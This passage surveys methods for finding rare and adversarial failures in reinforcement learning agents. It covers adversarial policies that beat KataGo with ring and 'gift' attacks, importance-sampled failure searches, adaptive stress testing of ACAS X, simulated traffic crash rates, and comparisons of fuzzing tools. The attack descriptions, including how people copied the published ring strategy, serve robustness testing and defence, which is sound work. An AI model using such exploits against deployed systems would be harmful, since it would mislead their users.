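| 2022, before the defence | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023 | Original ring attacker | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |

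The defence did make attacks harder. According to the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the ring attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu, writing as lightvector, explained that an early retrained network had improved mostly in positions shortly before the capture. An attacker who made the capture inevitable much earlier could probably still win.

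The "gift" attack exposes a separate fault. KataGo gives up two stones and needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. More search weakens this attack faster than it weakens the ring attacks.

Tseng and colleagues also retrained a KataGo network and its attacker in turn for nine rounds. Given enough search, the final network nearly always beat the earlier attackers. But the last attacker, which still used rings, won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended network, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Humans find the variations about equally easy to defend against, so the network had apparently learned to handle particular rings but not rings in general.

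The network's design was another possible cause of the fault. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up information about the whole board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but a retrained attacker still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They concluded that self-play was a likely remaining cause.

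In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained their full-size Go networks on games between strong human players, with no self-play. On 24 games from the original ring attacker, they measured an attack probability of 70.44% for a purely convolutional network and 23.91% for one that mixed in transformer layers. Self-play can't be the only cause of the weakness, then. A shortage of rings in the training games would explain the failures both with and without self-play, since people seldom build rings either. A network's design seems to affect how badly it fails, though a fixed set of old games is a much easier test than an attacker retrained against the new network.

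In the Go Magic interview, Wu said that extra training examples have taught KataGo to judge correctly the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still called the underlying problem unsolved, because rings, eyes and surrounding groups can combine in too many ways to cover, and the network will still misjudge some of them. KataGo has since released stronger networks based on transformers, and AI Sensei, a Go teaching service that uses them, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the new networks handle rings better, because KataGo was already very strong when it lost to the first attackers.

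### Does the fault matter in use?

The fault hardly matters to most of KataGo's users, who use the program to practise or to analyse their own games. Large rings seldom appear in those games, and nobody is trying to deceive the program. A tester who weighted failures by how often they occurred in games before 2022 would have given this one a weight close to zero. Finding it also took a lot of computing power, since the ring attacker needed about 14% as much as KataGo's own training.

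But only the first attacker had to do that work. Once the games were public, a person could learn the strategy by studying them. In the thread where lightvector posted, another member pointed to a report that a 5-kyu player, an amateur far below professional level, had used it successfully. People also beat FineArt with the same idea, even though its developers keep the program closed, so keeping the network secret offered little protection.

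Even a few such players can change a program's record. Suppose a bot on a public server loses one game in 10,000 to ordinary opponents. If one opponent in 1,000 tries the ring attack and it works 90% of the time, the bot loses nine more games in 10,000, and the attack accounts for about 90% of its losses. Nobody could have predicted this from past games, because publishing the attack changed how people play against the bot.

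## Rare failures: searching among true starting conditions

An agent that seldom fails can pass a long series of random tests. If p is the probability of failure in one episode, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent episodes is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e⁻ᵖᴺ when p is small. This drops to 5% when pN is about 3, so a tester needs about 3/p episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. An agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes would need about 330,000 episodes of testing.

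Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with a simulated humanoid robot that had to stay standing. Training took fewer than 300,000 episodes, so a convincing random test would have needed more episodes than training did. By the same formula, a tester who sees no failures in N episodes can rule out only failure rates above about 3/N, at 95% confidence. Showing that a car crashes less than once in 100 million miles would therefore take about 300 million miles without a crash.

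Uesato and colleagues searched for starting conditions from which the agent would fail. The agent received accurate observations, and every starting condition came from its ordinary range, so the failures were functional.

### Learning from weaker agents

A pixel attack can follow the network's gradient towards a wrong action. A search among starting conditions has much less to go on, because each run ends in either a fall or no fall, and nearly always in no fall. Uesato and colleagues got around this by using earlier versions of the same agent, which fell far more often:

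1. During training, record each episode's starting condition x, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the training method added to the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed. Discard the earliest episodes, when it failed very often.
2. Train a second network, f, to predict the probability of failure from this information.
3. Draw many new starting conditions at random and use f to score them, which costs almost nothing.
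4. Run the agent from the start with the highest predicted risk. If it succeeds, return to step 3.

For the humanoid, a starting condition was a standing pose. Uesato and colleagues took the poses from another agent's runs and left out every run that ended in a fall. That agent had therefore stayed up from each pose, which is good evidence that the tests were valid. The researchers also tested a driving agent in a racing simulator, where the starting condition was the shape of the track and a failure was any collision with a wall.

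Across five driving agents, random testing took a median of 1,000 episodes to find a failure, and the guided search took 5. Across five humanoid agents, the medians were 110,000 and 33. The median reductions were 198-fold and 3,100-fold. The reduction in time was smaller because the predictor also needed training. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours to find a failure, while the guided search took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training the predictor.

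A simpler method is to rerun the starts that caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of about 10,000 episodes but found no failures for one of the five agents. That agent had learned to handle all the starts that had made it fail in training, but it still fell from other poses.

### From failures to a failure rate

A search that deliberately picks hard starts finds failures more often than they would occur in use. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. Let P(x) be the ordinary probability of starting condition x, and Q(x) the probability with which the tester picks it. The estimated failure rate after n runs is

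p̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · cᵢ, where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x),

and cᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. A failure counts for less if the tester picked its starting condition more often than it would normally occur.

Suppose 1% of starts are awkward poses, and the robot falls from 1% of those and never from any other pose. The true failure rate is one in 10,000. A tester who picks awkward poses half the time gives each run from an awkward pose a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. In 1,000 runs, about 500 start from awkward poses and about 5 end in a fall, so the estimate is 5 × 0.02/1,000, or one in 10,000. A tester who does 1,000 random runs instead has a 90% chance of seeing no falls.

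The choice of Q affects how much the estimate varies between sets of runs. The variance depends on the sum of P(x)²f(x)/Q(x) over all starts, which is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)·√f(x). Uesato and colleagues therefore drew starts at random and kept each with probability √f(x). If f overstates every risk by the same factor, the error cancels out of the weights, so the weaker agents' higher failure rate does no harm as long as they fail from the same kinds of start as the agent being tested.

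To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, the weighted method needed 750 driving episodes, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000, compared with 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an accurate estimate has to include every important kind of failure.

Suppose that in the example another 0.1% of starts are twisted poses, which the predictor wrongly rates as safe, and the robot falls from 10% of them. The true failure rate is now two in 10,000. If the tester picks twisted poses only once in 100,000 draws, each has a weight of 0.001/0.00001 = 100. A set of 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain no fall from a twisted pose, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. If one such fall does occur, it adds 100/1,000 to the estimate, raising it to about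 10%. The average over many repetitions is correct, but hardly any single estimate is close to the true rate.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on language models, calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can ruin an estimate even as the search finds more failures. Testers can protect against it by giving every starting condition a minimum chance of selection, as He, Tian and colleagues (2026) do in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. If all candidates are equally likely in use and the tester picks a tenth of the runs uniformly at random, no weight can exceed 10.

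That limit helps little if the tester changes the conditions at every step, because the weights multiply. Ten steps with a weight of 10 each give a combined weight of 10 billion. He and colleagues warn that their own weights can become large in this way.

### Whether weaker agents fail in related ways

Uesato and colleagues say that the guided search is insufficient if the weaker agents' failures look nothing like the final agent's. They checked their humanoid estimates against 20 million random episodes and found good agreement, but few testers could run such a check outside a fast simulator. A less demanding safeguard is to run random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

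Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, repeated the method on a car brake trained by reinforcement learning. On a road with a patch of different friction, the guided search needed an average of 36 episodes to find a failure, while random testing needed 22,252. But the predictor's quality varied greatly between training runs. They attributed this to uneven progress in training, which can make earlier failures predict the final agent's failures poorly. Adding a statistical model of the known failures, updated after each new one, cut the average to 5 episodes.

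Uesato and colleagues also found that later versions of an agent were not always more reliable. They compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. In random testing, 36 never failed, so the tester had no basis for choosing among them. The version chosen using weighted estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

A rare failure can still be an invalid test if no policy could have avoided it. In a simpler braking scenario, the car detects an obstacle 100 m ahead and only its initial speed varies. Random testing found a failure about once in 10,700 episodes. If these failures were the fastest starts, they began at about 79 mph or more, and stopping in time required steady braking of at least 6.2 m/s². That is feasible on a good dry road but perhaps not on a wet one, so the tester needs to know the road's friction before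 blaming the policy.

### A lead car that reversed a ranking

The behaviour of others can also create dangerous situations after the start. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) tested two neural networks that control a car's speed to keep it two seconds behind the car in front. One network had learned by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning.

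Neither network had a collision in ten hours of simulated driving behind a lead car with scripted movements, including emergency manoeuvres. The imitation network looked safer because it stayed at least 23.8 m from the lead car, while the reinforcement learning network came within 7.8 m.

Kuutti and colleagues then trained the lead car to make the gap as short as possible. The lead car controlled only its own acceleration, within the same limits as in the scripted tests, and the follower's readings stayed accurate. The researchers ran each network through 50,000 episodes of up to five minutes. The lead car caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation network and 16 with the reinforcement learning network. All 16 happened when the lead car was allowed to drive faster than the speeds in the networks' training range.

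The collisions exposed a fault in the imitation network, which kept accelerating whenever the gap was longer than two seconds, even if the lead car was braking and the follower was closing in fast.

This comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the search, because the adversarial tests lasted over 8,000 hours and the scripted ones only ten. At speeds within the networks' training range, the lead car took an average of 563 episodes, or up to 47 hours of driving, to cause its first collision with the imitation network. A random lead car might also have caused collisions in that time. The reversed ranking is stronger evidence, since both networks faced lead cars with the same limits and the same amount of training. Which network would crash less on real roads depends on how often drivers brake and accelerate in these patterns.

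The limits on the lead car also determine whether the test is valid. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a lead car that drives backwards on a motorway, which no following car could handle safely. They write the rules for other road users in formal logic and reward the adversary for causing a failure only if it obeys them all.

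### Searching for the most likely failure

*Adaptive stress testing* avoids far-fetched failures by taking the probability of each event into account during the search. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. ACAS X is not a reinforcement learning agent, but the search method uses reinforcement learning. At each step it picks a disturbance xₜ, such as a turn by one of the pilots, and its reward has three parts:

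- log P(xₜ | sₜ) for each disturbance, where sₜ is the situation at that step
- a fixed bonus if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically
- if they do not, a penalty equal to the shortest distance between them

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely run earns the highest reward among those that end in a near collision.

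The starting positions for two aircraft came from a statistical model of US radar records. The search found near collisions from 18 of 100 such starts, and from 25 of 100 artificial starts with three aircraft. Given the same computing time, random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

The model's probabilities helped separate the more likely failures from the rarer ones. In one three-aircraft encounter, ACAS X told all three pilots to climb at the same rate, so they stayed at similar heights. The model gave this failure a much higher probability than most others, and the developers were already working on it. Other failures required a pilot to swerve suddenly up or down towards a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues think these failures are even rarer than their model estimated, because the simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic.

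### Crash rates in simulated traffic

Adaptive stress testing finds a likely failure but does not estimate the total failure rate. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combined an adversarial search with importance weights to estimate how often a self-driving car crashes. The surrounding vehicles mostly behaved as in recordings of real traffic. At selected moments, a trained neural network set the probability that one of them would make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in.

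The weight of a run is the product of P/Q over all its steps, where P is the probability of the manoeuvre in real traffic and Q is its probability in the test. In most steps the traffic behaves naturally, so the ratio is 1, which helps keep the product from becoming extreme.

In simulated drives of 400 m, the car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs in adversarial traffic and in 1.58 of every 10 million runs in natural traffic. The unweighted crash rate from adversarial traffic was therefore about 20,000 times too high, but the weighted estimate agreed with the natural rate.

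Estimating a failure rate takes more runs than seeing one failure. For a 30% margin of error at 90% confidence, random testing needs about 30 crashes, or 30/p runs, where p is the probability of a crash in each run. That came to 190 million runs in the study by Feng and colleagues, whose method needed an average of 91,000. They also drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks and reached the same precision in 156 and 117 runs, while random testing would have needed more than 20 million on each track. The car used Autoware, which is not a reinforcement learning agent, but the method would work the same way for one because it needs only the outcome of each run.

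Causing more crashes does not necessarily improve the estimate of the crash rate. In one version of the training, the adversarial vehicles caused more and more crashes, but the weighted estimate ended up below the true rate. The vehicles may have concentrated on some kinds of crash and neglected others, which would make the estimate too low.

Newer work tries to bound such errors. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that failure searches usually cover only part of the failure space, and derives error bounds for weighted estimates made from a finite number of runs. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that a policy breaks a safety rule, and retrains the agent from states that seem unsafe. Such bounds apply only to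 the situations the tester sampled from. Feng and colleagues mainly varied the other vehicles and the road layout, so their crash rate leaves out most failures that depend on the weather or a faulty sensor.

### Giving sensor errors a probability

A tester who finds a failure in a true situation can weight it by how often that situation occurs. This is usually not possible with an observation attack, because the only information available is a limit on the size of the false reading (the attack's budget), not how often such a reading would occur.

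One reply is that sensor errors have a probability distribution too. Lee and colleagues mention that their method could vary sensor noise, although their experiments used noiseless sensors. A search could pick an altimeter error at each step and lose more reward for less likely errors, as it does for a pilot's turns.

How well this works depends partly on the number of readings. Suppose an attack shifts every reading by ε in the most harmful direction, and ordinary noise shifts each reading by ε up or down with equal probability. With the lander's eight readings, the noise matches the attack about once in 256 steps. With the 28,224 pixel values of an Atari agent, the chance of a match on any step is one in 2²⁸²²⁴. The noise could do harm without matching exactly, but if all the pixels matter equally, noise with half the attack's effect would be 84 standard deviations from the noise's average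 effect.

A tester can assign a probability to a pixel attack, but that probability is practically zero if noise affects each pixel independently. Glare and dirt change many pixels together and are much more likely to make the agent fail. To estimate how often they do, the tester has to search among realistic patterns of glare and dirt instead of arbitrary pixel changes.

The reply is more convincing for robots with few readings, if the tester knows how errors develop over time. For example, a harmful sequence of orientation errors in the walking robot is much more likely if each error lasts a long time. Lee and colleagues and Feng and colleagues could estimate probabilities from large records of real traffic, and a tester of sensor errors needs equally good records of those errors. Deliberate sabotage remains hard to assign a probability to in either kind of test.

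### Unfamiliar inputs

Vardhan and Sztipanovits also object that attacks can give an agent inputs unlike anything in its training, and they argue that it is unfair to expect the agent to work on such inputs. Uesato and colleagues avoid this problem by searching only within the distribution on which the agent trained.

This is a good reason not to treat a failure under attack as evidence of how the agent performs in familiar conditions. But users care about the operating distribution, which can include situations that were missing from training. KataGo had seen few large rings of stones in training, and it lost games involving them even though the board was reported to it accurately.

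Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, show how badly an agent can cope with unfamiliar situations that it observes correctly. Their agents played Overcooked, in which one policy controlled two cooks who make and serve onion soup. Before each game, Wang and Liu made up to three changes to the kitchen that could happen in normal play, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. They chose the changes either at random or using the network's gradient.

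In the kitchen called Cross, the agents scored as follows:

| Training | Normal kitchen | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 400 | 36 | 5 |
| RADIAL, against small input changes | 288 | 48 | 51 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 392 | 173 | 91 |
| Wang and Liu's method | 460 | 279 | 196 |

Even random changes cut the ordinary agent's score by about 90%. The game was still playable, since the agent trained with Wang and Liu's method scored 279 under the same kind of change. Their method first teaches the agent to act in altered kitchens much as it would in the normal one, then continues reinforcement learning in both.

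RADIAL protected Atari agents well against pixel attacks but helped only a little here. Across six kitchens, its agents lost between 62% and 93% of their normal score under the chosen changes. They still outscored the ordinary agents in five of the six, so some of the protection may have carried over, but training on varied kitchens helped more in all six. Wang and Liu don't estimate how often a kitchen would start with stray objects in it, though a tester could count how often this happens in a real kitchen.

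## Search-based and fuzz testing: failures found with truthful inputs

Wang and Liu used the network's gradient to choose which objects to leave in the kitchen. Most tools that look for starting states from which the agent fails need no access to the network. They run the agent, measure how the episode went and use the result to choose the next starting state.

The approach comes from ordinary software testing, where *fuzzing* means giving a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs until something breaks. A fuzzer for a reinforcement learning agent repeats five steps:

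1. Pick a *seed*, a starting condition from a stored pool.
2. *Mutate* it by changing some of its values slightly.
3. Run the agent from the new start until the episode ends.
4. Apply the oracle and record any failure.
5. Use some signal from the run, such as the return, to decide whether the new start joins the pool and how often to pick it.

For the lander, a seed might be a push of 400 sideways and −900 vertically, and a mutation might change it to 430 and −940. If the craft lands but earns a lower return than before, the fuzzer keeps the new push and mutates it again. The drop in return is useful because a reliable agent passes nearly every run, so the pass/fail oracle alone gives little guidance.

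### Two ways to guide the search

MDPFuzz, a tool from 2022, selects seeds using return and novelty. Lin and colleagues explain that it uses the return to calculate how often to pick each seed. According to Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, it judges novelty by fitting a statistical model to the sequences of states it has already seen, and it keeps a seed whose sequence is unlikely under that model. Lin and colleagues switched the novelty signal off because analysing a single test took about 553 seconds for a simulated humanoid with 47 starting values.

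STARLA, the tool that Zolfagharian and colleagues built, searches among whole episodes instead of starting conditions. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, combines and alters the most promising ones, and repeats this for several generations. Three things make an episode promising:

- a low return
- a high probability of failure, as predicted by a random forest (a vote among many decision trees)
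- a narrow gap between the agent's first and second choice of action

STARLA combines two episodes by finding a state in each where the agent's Q-values are about the same, then joining the beginning of one episode to the end of the other. This saves simulator time because the joined episodes don't have to be run until the search is over, but the agent might never behave the way they show. STARLA mutates an episode by altering one state and running the agent from there.

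Zolfagharian and colleagues tested STARLA on Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and on a version of Mountain Car with a dangerous left-hand edge. They counted an episode as faulty if the cart left its track or the car crossed the edge. With the same number of episodes, STARLA found 25% more faulty episodes than random testing in Cart Pole and 11% more in Mountain Car. These gains are far smaller than those Uesato and colleagues reported, but the agents were also much worse. The Cart Pole agent failed in about a third of random episodes, so no search could have found more than about three times as many failures as random testing.

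STARLA's inputs are not strictly truthful, although Zolfagharian and colleagues object that attacks lead to unrealistic episodes. Some of its mutations imitate imprecise sensors. In the final check, the researchers rerun each joined episode, and if the agent chooses an unexpected action, they replace its observation with the one recorded in the episode. They argue that real sensors are also noisy and that the actual and recorded states were usually similar. In Cart Pole, 94% of the pairs had a cosine distance below 0.25. But cosine distance depends only on the angle between two lists of numbers, so doubling all four of the agent's readings would leave it at zero, and a distance of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees. Some of the failures may therefore depend on false readings.

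Zolfagharian and colleagues used decision trees to extract rules from the failures. These rules may be the most useful output, because they come much closer to describing a fault than a list of 2,000 failed episodes does. One Cart Pole rule describes a cart close to the right-hand edge with the pole leaning strongly to the right. The agent has to push right to save the pole, and this drives the cart off the track. This suggests that the real mistake came earlier, when the agent let the cart drift so close to the edge.

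### Five tools and random testing

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave MDPFuzz, four other tools and plain random testing 12 hours each on the same three agents. They repeated every run five times. The agents came from three environments:

- Mountain Car, where only the starting position varied
- BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot on rough ground, where 15 values described the start and the terrain
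- CARLA, a driving simulator, where 66 values set the route, the weather, the car's initial state and the positions of other vehicles

In random tests, the agents failed in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of runs respectively. Kang and colleagues call every failure a crash. In BipedalWalker this means a fall within 300 steps, in CARLA a collision or a failure to reach the destination within 200 steps, and in Mountain Car only that the car was too slow to reach the flag.

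MDPFuzz had been updated because a replication study found that simpler rules often did better than its original novelty signal. Mazouni and colleagues' QDFuzz sorts runs by how the agent behaved and keeps the lowest-scoring run of each type. CureFuzz favours situations that a small neural network predicts badly, on the assumption that they are new. SeqDivFuzz cuts a run short if it resembles earlier ones. G-Model trains a generative model, like those that produce images, to propose unusual starting states.

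| Method | BipedalWalker: runs | Crashes | Crashes per 100 runs | Kinds of crash | CARLA: crashes | Crashes per 100 runs | Kinds of crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3 | 13.0 | 291 | 15.2 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6 | 16.4 | 195 | 9.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 188 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
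| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 140 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 77 | 3.8 | 8.4 |

Much of the difference in BipedalWalker is due to speed. Random testing needs no calculation between runs, so it completed 60 times as many runs as SeqDivFuzz and found more crashes than every tool except MDPFuzz. In Mountain Car, random testing almost matched MDPFuzz, with 5,731 crashes to 5,861. QDFuzz had the highest crash ratio in BipedalWalker, so it might well find the most crashes on a real robot, where each run takes so long that the calculations add little to the total time.

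SeqDivFuzz and CureFuzz also discarded their seeds and stopped early, within eight hours in BipedalWalker. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in all five repetitions, the same as the number of initial seeds. That looks like the effect of a built-in limit, so the count is weak evidence of how many crashes CureFuzz could find.

None of these ratios estimates how often an agent will fail in use, because the tools deliberately pick hard starts and Kang and colleagues do not apply importance weights. The number of crashes also differs from the number of faults. Kang and colleagues count two crashes separately if either the seed or the agent's path differs. They point out that a car can hit the same obstacle from two slightly different positions for different reasons, such as a misjudgement in one case and a slow response in the other. Two crashes with the same cause would still be counted as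 two.

Kang and colleagues grouped crashes by how the agent moved, then counted the groups to compare the variety of crashes. They examined four falls from BipedalWalker. Two from one group were forward falls at low speed, and two from another were backward falls after the robot failed to recover its footing. This suggests that the groups reflect real differences in how the robot falls, although four falls are a small sample. The score used to choose the number of groups is undefined for a single group, so the lowest possible count is 2.0.

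MDPFuzz got this lowest result in CARLA, where it also found the most crashes. Returning to promising seeds can produce both results. Suppose an agent has two faults, each causing a crash in 1% of random runs. Random testing will find two crashes per 100 runs, split about evenly between the faults. Now suppose a fuzzer finds a crash from the first fault and spends half its remaining runs on slightly changed versions of that start, and half of those runs also crash. It will find about 26 crashes per 100 runs, nearly all from the first fault. In BipedalWalker, with far more runs, MDPFuzz found 13.0 kinds of crash, not many fewer than random testing.

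Crashes from more varied starting conditions are also not necessarily more varied themselves. In BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz's crashes came from an average of 8.0 groups of starting conditions, compared with 2.0 for every other method, but the robot's movements fell into only two groups, so it was failing in much the same ways on different ground.

Kang and colleagues found that different tools produced crashes from almost entirely different seeds, and they recommend combining tools. But crashes from different seeds do not show that the tools found different faults.

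### Ruling out impossible tests

A fuzzer that mutates terrain or traffic can easily create a situation that no agent could handle. Kang and colleagues therefore counted a crash only if a second, independently trained agent passed the same test. These second agents were more reliable than the ones under test. In random tests, they never failed in Mountain Car or BipedalWalker and failed in 2.5% of CARLA runs.

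A pass by the second agent shows that the test is possible, but the check discards every test that agent fails, including some that may be possible. For random tests in CARLA, this could remove up to about a third of the first agent's failures, since the first agent failed 7.2% of tests and the second failed 2.5%. The share could be larger for a fuzzer that concentrates on starts that are hard for both agents.

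The discarded failures may include some of the most important ones, because agents trained in similar ways can share a fault. KataGo and several other Go programs all misjudged large rings of stones, so a tester who used one of them to validate tests of another could have discarded the games that revealed the problem.

*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) replaces the second agent with a planner. Its tool, AIProbe, spreads tests evenly over the possible settings, then searches in the simulator for any sequence of actions that completes each task. AIProbe attributes a failure to the agent if the planner finds such a sequence, and to the environment if none exists.

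Separating impossible tasks from agent errors made a large difference in Lava, a grid where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava. This agent plans its route from a model of the grid instead of using reinforcement learning. Of 10,000 generated tasks, an average of 6,815 had no safe route, and the agent completed all the others. A tester who counted every failure as an agent error would have reported thousands of errors when there were none. CureFuzz reported about 214,000 failures for this agent, and if AIProbe's tasks are representative, nearly all of them came from impossible tasks. When Mehta and colleagues removed the lava from the agent's model, the agent failed about 2,138 of the 3,185 tasks that had a solution.

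The planner avoids the problem of shared faults, but its results are sometimes inconclusive. In Flappy Bird, a game about steering a bird between pipes, the search ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 tasks. In BipedalWalker, rounding errors in the physics software can make the same actions produce different results. Mehta and colleagues counted 7,880 failures there but could not tell which were the agent's fault.

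A planner can also set too strict a standard, because it can go back and try different sequences of actions, while the agent gets a single attempt with limited readings. For the lander, a planner could find a sequence that happens to counter a sudden gust of wind, which no pilot could have predicted from the eight readings. AIProbe would then attribute the crash to the agent, even though the agent had no way to avoid it.

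### What retraining repaired

Training an agent on the crashes a fuzzer finds should help remove the faults that caused them. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker agent on data in which about half of the steps led to crashes and the rest came from its original training. They then gave every method another 12 hours to test the retrained agent. The table shows the crashes that three of the methods found.

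| Source of the crashes used for retraining | Found by random testing | Found by MDPFuzz | Found by QDFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 4,399 | 8,952 | 2,418 |
| Random testing | 4,044 | 6,763 | 1,179 |
| MDPFuzz | 3,927 | 7,203 | 983 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 3,629 | 8,353 | 496 |
| QDFuzz | 5,062 | 11,702 | 1,414 |

Retraining the agent on crashes found by QDFuzz reduced the number QDFuzz could find by 41.5%. This was the largest improvement among the tests in which the same tool supplied the crashes and tested the retrained agent. But random testing found 15% more crashes than before retraining, and MDPFuzz found 31% more, so testing only with QDFuzz would have made the agent seem much safer than it was.

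The agent's results on 1,000 random starts help to explain this. Its failure rate rose from 1.6% to 1.9% after retraining on QDFuzz's crashes. Retraining fixed about 12 of the 16 original failures but introduced about 15 new ones. The overall increase is small enough to be chance, but the turnover in which starts fail is large.

SeqDivFuzz found by far the fewest crashes, but only retraining on those crashes reduced the number found by all six methods. Kang and colleagues think this is because the tool avoids near-duplicates. At least for this agent, the number of crashes a tool finds is a poor guide to how useful they are for repair.

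Kang and colleagues also trained a monitor to recognize an approaching crash from 25 steps of readings and actions. A monitor trained on one tool's crashes correctly classified runs from another tool at least 93% of the time. Kang and colleagues suggest that crashes from different tools share features. However, these were the last 25 steps before each crash, when the robot may already have been toppling, and falls can look alike at that stage even if different faults caused them.

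### Starting with the hardest cases

Lin and colleagues propose Prior Random Testing, which relies on a person's judgement of what makes the task hard and uses no signal from earlier runs. For the lander, the hardest starts should be those with the strongest pushes, at the edges of the permitted range. For Mountain Car, they should be those near the bottom of the valley with no speed.

The method places each new test in the emptiest part of the range. Suppose a value can range from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test goes at or close to 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, because the midpoint of the widest gap, 0.5, is only 0.2 from its nearest. The test after that goes near 0.5. The rule tends to test the edges first and then the middle. If the hardest cases are in the middle, as in Mountain Car, a simple formula swaps the edges and the middle.

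Lin and colleagues chose agents that failed in fewer than 0.5% of random runs and counted the tests needed to find the first failure. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |

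MDPFuzz found the most crashes in all three environments that Kang and colleagues used, but in another study it did worse than random testing in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The two studies measure different things. A fuzzer that keeps returning to a known failure will have a high total after 12 hours, but returning to that failure doesn't help it find the first one.

The return also guides the search better in some environments than in others. In Cart Pole, every successful run earns exactly 500 points, so the return doesn't indicate where the failures are. In Lunar Lander, some safe landings from the middle of the range earn low returns, which draws the search away from the failures near the edge. In Mountain Car, low returns surround the failing region and lead MDPFuzz straight to it, but its count of 96 excludes the 2,000 successful runs that Lin and colleagues gave it as preparation.

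The weakness of Prior Random Testing is that it starts with the inputs where a person expects failures. In Mountain Car, the failures were some way from the predicted spot, so the method took longer to find them. It can find failures that nobody would predict, like KataGo's with large rings, only by testing evenly across the rest of the range. That works for a lander with two starting values, but with 47 values it can't cover much of the range.

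### Predicting whole episodes

*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends Uesato and colleagues' idea of predicting failures from the agent's training records. DreamTest learns a *world model*, a network that predicts step by step what the agent will observe and do next. For each candidate start, it uses this model to generate several imagined episodes and scores the start by how likely those episodes are to end in failure. It then runs only the highest-scoring starts in the real simulator.

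With 50 simulator runs for each method, the best versions of DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures for a parking agent, 21.5 for a humanoid and 12.2 for DonkeyCar, a simulated car that drives by camera. The best methods without a learned predictor found an average of 0.7, 4.0 and 0.7 for the same three agents. Fifty runs are probably far too few for a method like MDPFuzz, which learns by trial and error.

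Xu and colleagues also identify two problems in earlier studies. The first is *stale labels*. Training records show whether the agent failed at the time, but it may have improved since. When they reran recorded starts with the final agent, the result changed in 2.0% of cases for parking, 7.9% for the humanoid and 10.0% for DonkeyCar.

These percentages understate the problem because most of the records are passes. About 60% of the parking agent's recorded failures (71 of roughly 118) became passes. The share was similar for the humanoid and about 38% for DonkeyCar. Chance events in the simulator may have caused some of the changes, but a tester who trusted the old records would have been wrong about a large share of the failures.

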